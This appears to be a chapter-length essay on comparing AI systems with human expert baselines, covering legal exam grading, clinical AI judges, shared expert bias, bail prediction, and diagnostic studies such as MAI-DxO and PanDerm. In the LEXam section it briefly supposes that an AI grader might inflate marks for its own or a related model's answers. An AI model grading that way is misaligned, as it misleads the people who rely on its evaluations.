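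*AltRA-Test* (2026) removes the requirement that the same experts judge every case. It repeatedly draws a few human answers for each case, replaces one with the AI's, and checks whether the mixed panel agrees almost as much as the all-human panel, or more. About 100 cases are often enough for the test. AI models passed in about half of the real-world comparisons, and the result depended mainly on the task.

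### Three legal experts and an AI grader

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used the alternative annotator test to check an AI grader. It contains 7,537 questions based on 340 law exams from the University of Zurich, and 2,841 of the questions require a written answer. Three AI models scored each written answer produced by the AI models being tested, and the team used the lowest of the three scores. They did this partly because the graders were also among the models being tested, and a grader might inflate the marks for its own answers or those of a related model.

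Three legal experts then marked the same 50 answers from 0 to 10 without seeing any other marks. All had a Swiss master's degree in law and had completed or were pursuing a doctorate. Their marks differed by an average of 1.95 points, so an AI grader could differ considerably from any one of them without being unusual.

Fan and colleagues left out each expert in turn and checked whether the AI grader or that expert was closer to the average of the other two. The AI grader was closer on 36 of the 50 answers in the first comparison, 34 in the second and 37 in the third. Because Fan and colleagues set the tolerance at zero, the grader had to do significantly better than each expert to win, and it did so in all three comparisons.

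If the experts' marks for each answer were scattered independently around a common centre, following the same bell curve, a grader that always gave the exact centre would beat the left-out expert about 70% of the time. The AI grader beat the left-out expert 68% to 74% of the time, so on these answers it was about as close to the experts' shared view as possible under these assumptions.

The result is good evidence that the AI grader could replace one of these experts in marking similar answers. It can't show that the marks were legally correct, because the test compares the grader only with experts. Fifty answers are also too few to reveal rare mistakes or weaknesses in particular areas of law. Fan and colleagues examined four AI models as individual graders and found the largest gaps between AI and human marks on answers that the humans disagreed about.

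The test also doesn't measure how well AI answers law exams. GPT-5 had the highest average mark for written answers among the 35 models tested, at 70.2. Judging whether that is good by the standards of law students or lawyers would require marks for students or lawyers who answered the same questions.

### Which disagreements to settle and which to keep

In medicine, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, ask for similar evidence before teams rely on AI judges, models that grade text written by other AI systems. Several clinicians should apply the same rubric to the same cases, without seeing the judge's scores or each other's, and the team should decide in advance how to resolve disagreements. The clinicians' scores then provide a matched baseline for the judge. A 20% rate of disagreement between the judge and a clinician would be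 ordinary if clinicians disagreed with each other on 18% of notes, but worrying if they did so on 3%.

In an audit of 124 urology consultations, an AI auditor flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists used the same guidelines and transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which flags were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on whose judgment was the reference. For example, if one urologist accepted 70% of the flags and another accepted 40%, the auditor would look mostly right to the first and mostly wrong to the second.

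Many teams have no such baseline. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges. Thirteen of the studies had no validation by human experts, and the others used a median of three experts.

Their rule for handling disagreement depends on the criterion. Suppose a doctor told a patient to seek emergency care if chest pain returned. The note either preserves that instruction or doesn't, so if clinicians disagree, the team should adjudicate and score the AI judge against the result. But clinicians can reasonably differ on whether the note is complete enough. In that case, the team should keep the disagreement, check whether the AI judge falls within the clinicians' range, and report where it falls.

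This is a sound rule, but some criteria are hard to classify. A note with the instruction "seek help if symptoms get worse" may or may not preserve the emergency instruction, depending on how the rubric defines "preserve". Clarifying the definition would settle that disagreement better than asking another clinician to vote. The team should also classify the criteria before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could excuse the AI judge's mistakes as reasonable differences.

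Falling within the range also becomes easier as the panel grows. If all clinicians are equally qualified and never give identical scores, a fourth clinician's score will fall within the range of the other three only half the time, while a tenth's will fall within the range of the other nine 80% of the time. An AI judge that falls outside a three-person range on half of the notes may therefore be no more unusual than another clinician. The team could leave out each clinician in turn, measure how often that clinician falls within the others' range, and score the AI judge against the same smaller panels.

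### When the lone dissenter is right

Even a carefully collected soft label can mislead. Suppose four of five dermatologists call a mole harmless and the fifth calls it melanoma after noticing a small blue-white patch that the others missed. A biopsy would confirm the cancer. An AI that states a 20% chance of melanoma gets the best (lowest) possible expected score against these five opinions, 0.16. One that detects the patch and states 95% gets 0.72. Against the biopsy result, the first AI would score 0.64 and the second 0.0025.

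The evaluator cannot tell from the votes alone whether this is the case or the dissenter mistook a reflection for a patch. The evaluator can ask every expert to mark the part of the image that decided their answer. If a dissenter marked something the others did not, the evaluator shows it to the other experts, without revealing who marked it or how anyone voted, and asks them to judge the image again.

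If the others now see melanoma, they had probably missed the sign, and the evaluator should replace the soft label with the revised answer. This is what usually happened with fractures in the study by Duggan and colleagues. If the others examine the patch and still consider the mole harmless, the disagreement is about what the patch means, and the soft label should stay until a biopsy can settle it.

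Experts may also change their answers just because someone pointed out a spot. The evaluator can check for this by also marking irrelevant features on moles that biopsies have shown to be harmless. If the experts often change their answers about those moles too, their change of mind about the first mole is weak evidence.

The check works only if at least one expert notices the sign. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, dermatologists did poorly on a set of difficult skin images, even though tissue samples had confirmed 245 of the 254 labels whose source the researchers could trace. If all five dermatologists miss the patch on such an image, the soft label will show them all agreeing that the mole is harmless.

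## When the experts share a bias

A *shared bias* is an error that most members of a panel make in the same direction. It can come from a textbook, a grading scale or a habit of the whole profession. It is hard to notice because experts who make the same error agree with each other, and evaluators usually take agreement as a good sign.

Suppose a hospital files X-rays of patients who were lying down as if they had been standing. Hearts look larger in that position, so radiologists overestimate their width by 2 percentage points on average. Individual estimates scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 3. If *n* radiologists average their estimates, the expected squared error is

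2² + 3² / *n*

That comes to 13 for one radiologist, 5.8 for five and 4.1 for a hundred. Adding radiologists shrinks the part that comes from scatter, but the 4 that comes from the bias stays.

Other ways of combining opinions have the same weakness. In a discussion, a radiologist who suspects the truth has to persuade colleagues who all see a wide heart. Condorcet's theorem no longer applies, and the Dawid–Skene method would rate that radiologist as the least reliable.

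When experts share a bias, an AI can lose points for being right. Suppose the panel is wrong on 10 of 100 X-rays. One AI is right on 95, including those 10, so it matches the panel on 85. A second AI repeats all 10 of the panel's errors and adds 2 of its own, so it is right on 88 but matches the panel on 98. An evaluator who treats the panel's answers as correct would score the second AI 13 points higher, even though it is less accurate. AIs trained on experts' labels are likely to resemble the second one.

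### Knee pain and the radiologists' scale

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee, in which the joint deteriorates, from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Researchers developed the scale decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. One explanation was that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress. In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues tested whether the scale instead overlooked painful damage inside the knee.

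Pierson and colleagues used X-rays of 4,172 people in the United States who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The patients had also answered a questionnaire about pain during everyday movements, which gave each knee a score from 0 to 100. The researchers trained a neural network mainly to predict that score from the X-ray, then tested it on 1,295 patients whose X-rays were not used in training. If they had used the radiologists' grades as the target, the network would have learned to reproduce the scale they wanted to check.

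To see how much of the racial gap each measure explained, they compared patients with the same severity. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on average. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade the gap was still 9.7 points, but among patients with the same algorithmic score it was 6.1. The algorithm also explained more of the gaps by income and education:

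| Patients compared | Gap in pain score | Explained by radiologists' grade | Explained by algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

For race, the algorithm explained 4.7 times as much as the radiologists' grade, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.2 to 11.8.

The grade and the other features that radiologists commonly record accounted for only 73% of the variation in the algorithm's scores. An evaluator who treated the radiologists' readings as correct would have counted much of the remaining variation as error, even though it contained information about pain. Pierson and colleagues found that the radiologists' grade added no detectable information about how much a knee hurt beyond what the algorithm's score provided.

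The network may have learned to recognise a patient's race from the X-ray and predict more pain for Black patients, but two checks suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The network predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade even within racial groups. A version trained without any Black patients, which could not have learned that shortcut, still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Versions trained on equally large but diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. Pierson and colleagues attribute this improvement to diversity in the training data, which may have let the network learn signs of damage that are more common in Black patients. But recognising race could also have produced some of it.

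The study shows that the scale missed something relevant to pain, but it does not show that the algorithm can reliably estimate any one patient's pain. The algorithm accounted for 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the grade. The comparison also favoured the algorithm, because the Kellgren–Lawrence scale measures visible joint damage and was not designed to predict a questionnaire score. The choice of measure could still matter a great deal to patients. In a simulation, replacing the grade with the algorithm's score raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%. Pierson and colleagues call this analysis speculative because they could not observe how surgeons decide.

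*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) uses the study as an example of an algorithm built to remedy a health disparity, at a time when most of the debate was about algorithms that made disparities worse. Unlike the study, *Machine learning as an adjunct to expert observation* (2023) had a network grade X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale itself. Among women in a group of 359 older people from Hertfordshire, England, the network's grades distinguished those with pain about as well as the clinicians' grades did. The abstract reports no advantage over the clinicians, which is what one would expect from a program that uses their scale.

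Pierson and colleagues could not tell which features of the knee their network relied on. In *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) suggest one candidate, damage to cartilage and the meniscus, which is defined on MRI scans but which they inferred from ordinary X-rays. Such damage may not explain the racial gap, however. About a fifth of the observations in the 2021 study came with MRI scans, and the gap persisted in that subset even after Pierson and colleagues allowed for radiologists' readings of the scans.

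### Letting outcomes decide

The usual way around a shared bias is to score both the experts and the AI against something that does not depend on expert opinion, such as a biopsy, a follow-up scan or a later event. Schiratti, Dubois and colleagues (2021), in *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI*, trained a program to predict which knees would lose joint space within 12 months. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen knee that lost joint space gets a higher score than one that did not, was 65%. Trained radiologists scored 58.7% on a similar task. Guessing would give 50%, so neither did very well, which a vote among the radiologists could not have shown.

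Outcomes also have limits. Doctors usually decide who gets the test. If they biopsy only moles that look suspicious to them, a melanoma that they all consider harmless never reaches the laboratory. If an AI flags it, that correct warning will count as a false alarm. Treatment can also hide whether an AI was right. When a doctor acts on its warning and the patient stays well, the warning may have been wrong or the treatment may have worked.

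A study can also measure the wrong outcome. Joint space is easier to measure than pain, but a patient may care only about the pain. A better outcome takes longer to measure, and by then the developer may have replaced the program.

### What would the jailed defendant have done?

Bail decisions show how hard it can be to use outcomes. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes how judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial by predicting whether they would fail to appear in court. The court learns whether released defendants appear, but nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. The decisions under study therefore determine which cases have a known outcome, which is called the *selective labels problem*.

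Suppose judges release 70 of 100 defendants and 14 of those miss court. An algorithm would have jailed 10 of the 70 and released 10 of the 30 whom the judges jailed. According to court records, 6 of the 10 it would have jailed missed court, so jailing them would have prevented those 6 absences. The 10 it would have released were in jail, so we don't know how many would have missed court. Under the algorithm, anywhere from 8 to 18 defendants could therefore have missed court, compared with 14 under the judges.

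An evaluator who assumes that these 10 would have behaved like released defendants of the same age with the same charge and record could be wrong, because the judges may have jailed them for something that is not in the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom. Doctors' records have the same gap. Jung, Shroff and colleagues point out in *Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis for Offline Policy Evaluation* that historical data generally cannot show directly what would have happened if a doctor or judge had followed an algorithm's recommendation. A sensitivity analysis calculates how much the hidden facts would have to matter to change the conclusion. In this example, the algorithm does worse than the judges only if more than 6 of the 10 would have missed court.

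Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences between judges to get around part of the problem. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants on average. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100 and a strict one releases 70. The comparison then works like this:

1. Start with the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose behaviour is on record. Say 20 of them missed court.
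2. Have the algorithm jail the 20 that it considers riskiest. Say 10 of those had missed court.
3. Compare the 70 who remain with the strict judge's 70.

The algorithm's group has 10 missed appearances. If the strict judge's group has 14, the algorithm chose better, since both released the same number of people. This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done.

This comparison gives the algorithm some help, because the lenient judge has already picked 10 defendants to jail, perhaps using information that only someone in the courtroom would have. The test is fair only if the strict judge is about as good at spotting such defendants. The comparison also cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released defendants whom even lenient judges jail.

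In one policy simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without changing the share of defendants in jail, or reduce the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Either policy would release some people whom judges had jailed, so these figures depend on estimates of how those people would have behaved. This makes them weaker evidence than a comparison that uses only released defendants.

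### Judges may want something else

The main objection is that judges may have aims other than preventing the outcome the algorithm predicts. Suppose a judge releases a mother of three who has a 30% chance of missing court and jails a man with no children who has a 20% chance. If the only aim were to prevent missed appearances, the judge released the wrong person. But the judge may have estimated both risks correctly and released the mother because of her children.

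Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated this and checked two aims that judges might have, preventing violent crime and avoiding racial inequity. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains could be achieved while reducing racial disparities. This is a good answer for those two aims, but it cannot cover aims that nobody recorded.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found evidence consistent with bail judges trying to avoid blame. Some judges received an algorithm's recommendation and others did not. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame if a released defendant went on to commit a violent crime. If fear of blame does influence judges, most of them probably share a bias toward detention, because a judge may be criticized for releasing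 someone who turns violent but rarely for jailing someone who would have been harmless.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a statistical test for systematic prediction mistakes under certain assumptions about judges' aims and information. Roughly, the test lets a judge weigh jail against missed court appearances in any way, but assumes that some facts about a defendant matter only as clues to risk. Suppose a judge releases one group of defendants, half of whom miss court, and jails another group that differs only in those clues. If more lenient judges' cases indicate that at most a fifth of the jailed group would have missed court, no way of weighing the two harms explains both decisions. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct, as Courthouse News' *Can algorithms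 help judges make decisions* reports. That is strong evidence that other aims don't explain every judge's decisions, though they may still explain those of many of the remaining judges.

Random assignment can also reveal a bias in the judges' decisions as a group. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used random assignment to estimate how white and Black defendants in New York City differed in their risk of misconduct. They concluded that discrimination caused more than two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates, though its extent varied considerably. An evaluator who treated the judges' usual decisions as correct would penalise an AI for departing from that pattern, and an AI that learned to predict judges' rulings could reproduce it.

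### When the AI helps set the answer

The AI itself can also bias the standard it is judged against, which is called incorporation bias. The coin-tossing doctors who sat on their own panel showed how much this can inflate a score. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* describes a subtler version in the study it criticises, which used the AI's output to help decide which findings were correct and which were ambiguous.

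Suppose all the radiologists call 50 findings normal, and the AI wrongly calls 5 of them abnormal. If the evaluator counts any disagreement, including the AI's, as ambiguity, those 5 findings move into the ambiguous group, and the AI gets a perfect score on the 45 "clear" findings that remain. The veterinary study used the variance of the answers instead, but according to the commentary, this measure could also confuse a difficult X-ray with a mistake by the AI. The study's claim that the AI did better than the median radiologist on both clear and ambiguous cases is therefore unreliable.

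The study's definition of abnormal may have put the radiologists at a further disadvantage. It included insignificant abnormalities, which radiologists often leave out of their reports because these findings don't affect the animal's care. According to the commentary, a radiologist who left one out would appear to have missed it.

### Re-examining only the disagreements

An AI can also influence the reference standard even if its output isn't counted as a vote, when experts recheck only the cases where the AI and the doctor differ, as some of the eye-screening teams did. Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, compared an AI program with the original radiology reports on CT scans of 3,316 patients with a suspected blood clot in the lungs. If the two agreed, the team accepted their answer as correct. Otherwise, two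 readers reviewed the scan, and a third settled any disagreement between them.

| AI and radiology report | Patients | Second look | Errors counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both found a clot | 633 | No | 0 |
| Neither found a clot | 2,588 | No | 0 |
| Only one found a clot | 95 | Yes | 94 |

Of the 94 errors, the radiologists made 69 (60 missed clots and 9 false alarms) and the AI made 25 (23 missed clots and 2 false alarms). (The published counts don't account for one of the 95 patients.) The study could not have found an error in the other 97% of patients, because when the radiologists and the AI both missed a clot, it counted both as correct.

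On these figures, the AI found 96.8% of clots and the radiologists found 91.6%. If both had missed a clot in 1% of the 2,588 patients in the middle row, there would have been 26 more clots, and the AI's sensitivity would be 93.4% and the radiologists' 88.4%. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not recheck these cases but say that shared errors would not have affected the comparison. They are nearly right, since the AI's lead would shrink only from 5.2 points to 5.0. But a hospital that wants to know how many clots the AI will miss needs the sensitivity itself.

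The comparison has a different weakness because the reviewers could see both the original report and the AI's output. Of the 60 clots that only the AI found, 46 were in the smallest branches of the arteries, where experts often disagree and false alarms are common. A reviewer may be inclined to accept a tiny spot that the AI has marked. The AI's lead in sensitivity would disappear only if 37 of the 60 clots were false alarms, which seems unlikely. But its lead in specificity would disappear if just 8 were, because the AI would then have 10 false alarms and the radiologists 9.

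*Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (Aslam, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to evaluate an AI on stomach biopsies from 848 cases in Wales. Any diagnosis on which the AI and the pathologist agreed was accepted, and experts who could see the earlier answers reviewed the rest. The paper reports that the AI found 100% of 40 cancers, including 39 that pathologists had identified and one that they had missed. A cancer that both missed would not be among the 40. The one extra cancer is convincing, however, because a tissue stain confirmed it independently of the AI's and the original pathologist's opinions.

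In *Accuracy of DentalMonitoring’s artificial intelligence*, McCray, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that finds broken braces in photographs. Three orthodontists first agreed on an answer for each case. If the AI gave a different answer, an outside expert saw both, with the AI's labelled, and decided which was correct. As in the eye-screening studies, this step could only raise the AI's score. McCray and colleagues acknowledge that nobody confirmed the findings by examining the patients in person, when a loose bracket would usually be easy to see.

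### Remedies and their costs

The easiest improvement is blinded review, in which reviewers do not know which answer came from the AI. It requires little more than different software. But reviewers who see no marks at all may overlook the same tiny clot that the first radiologist missed. As with the lone dissenter's mole, the evaluator can address this by showing reviewers the marked spot without saying who marked it, and by mixing in some irrelevant marks.

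To catch shared errors, reviewers also need to see a random sample of the agreed cases. In the lung study, they could have re-read 300 of the 2,588 scans on which neither the AI nor the radiologist had found a clot. If they found no clots, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the rate of shared misses was below 1%. The AI's sensitivity would then be at least about 93%, before allowing for the study's other uncertainties. If they found 3, the estimate would be about 26 missed clots in the full group, since each sampled scan represents nearly 9. Adding the 300 scans would give the reviewers about four times as much work as reading only the 95 disputed ones, but far less than re-reading everything. They should also be more careful than the original readers or have better information, since otherwise they may miss the same clots.

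Outside experts help when the bias is specific to one hospital or to the company that makes the AI. They do not help much if they learned the same rule from the same textbook as the original experts. They also cost more to recruit and may know less about the local patients and equipment.

Panels that mix specialties, countries or schools of practice are more likely to expose a shared bias. But if three of five members share the bias, a majority vote will still hide it, so the evaluator should compare each group's answers before combining them. Someone from another specialty may also disagree because they are less skilled at the task, so the evaluator needs an outcome to tell which group is right.

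Even a mixed panel can fail if all its members have to use the same flawed scale. A more diverse group of radiologists would probably have given the knees in the 2021 study much the same Kellgren–Lawrence grades, because the scale defines what they look for. Only the patients' own reports of pain showed that the scale was missing something.

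## Medicine: which doctors to compare with, and under what conditions

Even when a biopsy can show whether a diagnosis was right, an evaluator has to choose which doctors to compare with the AI. The choice depends on how expert those doctors should be, what conditions they should work under, and what care patients would get without the AI.

### Specialists, the available doctor or no doctor

Suppose a man in a small town has a dark mole. His family doctor identifies such moles correctly 60% of the time, a dermatologist four hours away does so 75% of the time, and an AI 70%. The AI is better than the family doctor but worse than the dermatologist. A developer who wants to claim that it is better than specialists has to test it against specialists in the disease, on the kind of cases those specialists see.

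Working conditions matter as much as training. In a clinic, a family doctor can feel a mole, compare it with others on the patient's back and ask a colleague to look. To show that an AI is *better than the doctor available*, a study must compare it with the sort of doctor the patient would see, working with their usual time, tools and information. A test that takes these away can show whether the AI or the doctor reasons better from the same few facts, but not which would give better care.

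If the man would otherwise see nobody for six months, the AI should be compared with whatever he would do in the meantime, such as searching the web or waiting. An AI could still be worse than no doctor if, for example, it wrongly told him that a melanoma was harmless and he cancelled an appointment he would otherwise have kept. The evaluator also has to test the AI on the man's own photographs and descriptions, since there would be no doctor to supply better ones.

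### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a test of their diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in the journal *Science*. The system has a language model play several doctors. Some propose diagnoses, while others look for weaknesses in those diagnoses or choose the next question or test. The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.

In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the doctor or AI starts with a short case summary that doesn't give away the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests one step at a time. A "gatekeeper" answers from the full case report, and invents a realistic result if the report doesn't contain one. A "judge" then scores the final diagnosis against the reference diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

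The main set contained 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (Antipov, 2026), the comparison group was made up of general practitioners, hospital generalists and emergency doctors, who worked alone but could use reference works and the internet. The table combines Antipov's figures with the cost of GPT-5 on its own, which comes from *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

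| | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost of tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with references | 36.1% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | about $8,400 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 83.2% | $5,431 |
| MAI-DxO, tighter budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| MAI-DxO, tightest budget | 79.6% | $1,303 |

Most of the lead over the doctors came from the language model, since MAI-DxO added only about 4 points to GPT-5's own score. MAI-DxO helped more by reducing the cost of testing.

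KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that diagnosis cost less with MAI-DxO than with doctors, which was true only when the system had a budget. Without one, it spent 15% more than the doctors. But it solved far more cases, so its tests cost about $6,500 per correct diagnosis, compared with about $13,000 for the doctors. These figures use simulated prices and leave out the cost of whatever follows a wrong diagnosis.

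### Were the doctors a fair comparator?

The main objection to the study is that generalists faced cases chosen for their difficulty without their usual tools. This objection was stronger against the study's first version, from 2025. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) reported that MAI-DxO solved up to 85% of the journal's cases. The 21 experienced American and British generalists it was compared with solved 19.9%. They could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

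Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) replied in *AI vs doctors* that such resources are central to modern medical practice, and that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions. According to Medical Economics, Microsoft had barred these resources to make the comparison direct. Barring them is a reasonable way to test what doctors can work out from memory, but the results can't support a claim about the doctors available in practice, who can use a computer.

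In the 2026 results, doctors without references solved 22.3% of the difficult cases, compared with 36.1% for those who had them. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the references closed almost a quarter of the gap between the doctors and MAI-DxO, leaving 47 percentage points that access to references does not explain.

Some of the remaining gap came from the choice of cases. Microsoft also tested MAI-DxO on 325 emergency admissions, which EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes as more typical. MAI-DxO was right in 80.3% of these cases and the doctors in 46.8%, so the gap shrank to about 34 points but was still very large. The AI's success on these cases is also less likely to come from having seen them in training, because researchers need special permission to see the hospital records, while the journal's cases are published.

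The study did not test specialists or teams of doctors, who, as Сизов points out, normally handle difficult cases like the journal's. To match MAI-DxO on these cases, a team would need to be 2.3 times as accurate as the generalists. That is possible if each case reaches the right specialist, but working out which specialist that is can be a large part of the diagnosis in a puzzling case. The fairest test would therefore let a generalist consult any specialist, and would count the cost of the consultations.

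Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in health care is the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply. Many patients can't get a specialist, which is a good reason to compare AI with generalists. That comparison supports the claim that MAI-DxO is better than the doctor available, but not that it is better than specialists. King also told Reuters, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," in defending the step-by-step format against the older multiple-choice tests, on which AI already gets nearly everything right.

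MAI-DxO's task was still tidier than an emergency doctor's. The gatekeeper gave it examination findings that somebody else had already recorded. Every difficult case also involved a disease, so the test could not measure how often the system would diagnose one in a healthy person. For the same reasons, the results provide little evidence about patients who have no doctor to examine them or order a scan.

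Other studies suggest that the AI's lead depends heavily on the cases and the doctors. Reason's *AI Is Already Beating Human Doctors in Medical Tests* (2026) describes experiments by Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center with o1, an older OpenAI model. On case studies, o1 included the right diagnosis in its list 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for physicians. On real emergency patients at triage, when staff decide who needs care first, it found the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases. Two attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for patients' care, did so in 55.3% and 50.0%. The AI's lead was therefore about 48 points on the case studies but only 12 to 17 points on the emergency patients. Two doctors are too few to show how a typical attending physician would have done.

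Everyday complaints are a better test of the available doctor than rare diseases, which are a small part of general practice. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a comparison of AI and physicians on common acute complaints. Their recommendations differed in 199 cases, and in 111 of those at least one gave inadequate or potentially harmful advice. The physician's advice was worse in 71 cases and the AI's in 40. The researchers concluded only that such a tool could help doctors decide, which is about as much as those numbers support. Like the studies that rechecked only disagreements, these figures leave out any cases where both gave the same bad advice.

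Microsoft's next study, at Beth Israel Deaconess, should give a more realistic human baseline. Patients will receive their usual care and also talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its conclusions with the ones their doctors reach independently.

### Dermatologists with different amounts of experience

In a study published in *JAMA Dermatology* in July 2026, Anriot and colleagues tested how well physicians with different levels of expertise diagnosed skin lesions. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports the results. Between March 2023 and August 2025, 652 physicians took the test a total of 1,092 times. Each of the 1,117 cases included the patient's details, the history of the lesion, an ordinary photograph and a close-up taken with a dermoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. The researchers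 deliberately included rare and difficult lesions and kept images of uneven quality.

The physicians and three AI models had to assign each lesion to one of nine categories. PanDerm is a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks.

| | Correct category |
|---|---|
| Older neural network | 56.7% |
| Physicians with under 1 year of dermoscopy | 59.1% |
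| All physicians | 65.9% |
| PanDerm with close-up, photograph and patient details | 66.3% |
| PanDerm with close-up only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with over 10 years of dermoscopy | 74.2% |

Given only the close-up image, PanDerm beat physicians with less than three years of experience, matched those with three to ten, and lost to those with more than ten. Its lead over the average physician therefore depends on who took the test. If nine in ten participants had come from the most experienced group and the rest from the least experienced, the physicians' average would have been 72.7%, slightly above the AI's score. An evaluator who reports that an AI beat "the average doctor" should also say how experienced the doctors were.

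The result also depends on which version of the AI is tested. Physicians had the photograph and the patient's details as well as the close-up, and the version of PanDerm given the same information showed no overall advantage over them. A version given less information did better, perhaps because the extra inputs interfered with the model's predictions. A clinic could reasonably use the better version. But a developer who tests several versions and advertises the best one should check it on new cases, because the highest of several scores is partly luck.

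The result was quite different on the simpler question of whether a lesion was malignant. PanDerm's balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the physicians. It also beat the physicians' consensus, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.78. But most of its lead in balanced accuracy came from correctly identifying harmless lesions, where its specificity was 94% and the physicians' was 65%. These figures imply that PanDerm caught about 70% of the malignant lesions and the physicians about 65%. The expert dermatologists caught the largest share.

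In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 lesions are malignant, PanDerm would miss about 30 cancers and raise 54 false alarms. The average physician would do clearly worse on both counts, missing about 35 cancers and raising 315 false alarms. An expert would miss fewer cancers than PanDerm but might send more people for unnecessary biopsies, so choosing between them means deciding how many extra biopsies are worth doing to find one more cancer.

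The study is good evidence in the AI's favour for patients who would otherwise see a beginner. It is much weaker evidence for patients with no doctor at all, because taking the close-up requires a dermoscope and someone who can use it.

### Emanuel and Khosla's argument for AI alone

Both studies compared AI with doctors who worked without it. In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and two co-authors argued in JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal, that AI alone is likely to outperform even doctors who use AI. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* limits this claim to cognitive work and names five tasks on which generative AI already equals or outperforms doctors: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing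 chronic disease. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes their forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for some real medical work by 2030.

Their most controversial claim is that once AI is consistently better than doctors, a doctor who checks its work will probably make it worse. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. If the doctor corrects 5 of its 10 errors but spoils 8 of its 90 right answers, the pair gets 87 right. If the doctor spoils only 2, they get 93. To help, the doctor must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the doctor must be more than 99 times as likely.

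As Emanuel and Khosla suggest, supervision therefore gets harder as AI improves. But an AI's higher average score doesn't prove that supervision does harm. A doctor who is less accurate overall may still catch many of the AI's errors by examining the patient, or by knowing that the patient never takes the pills on their medication list. Finding out whether supervision does harm requires testing the AI alone, doctors alone, and doctors with the AI on similar patients.

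The American Medical Association (AMA) rejected the conclusion. According to 凤凰网's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of WIRED's reporting, AMA chief executive John Whyte said that some of the studies cited in the essay were simulations, not blinded trials, and that some contradicted the essay's conclusions. He also pointed to a February 2026 article in *Nature*, which reported that most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from AI chatbots. Emanuel replied that the essay was a prediction about four years ahead, when AI would be much more advanced.

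Emanuel gives a good answer to doubts about whether AI is capable enough. AI is improving quickly, and according to Сизов, MAI-DxO already gets almost 87% of the difficult cases right with the newer GPT-5.5. But Emanuel's answer doesn't address Whyte's point about simulations, which even in 2030 won't show whether patients recover sooner or live longer. The finding about chatbots is relevant to the first of the five tasks, since an AI that diagnoses well from a complete record may do badly when a frightened patient leaves out the main symptom. Newer chatbots may ask better questions, which a trial with real patients could test.

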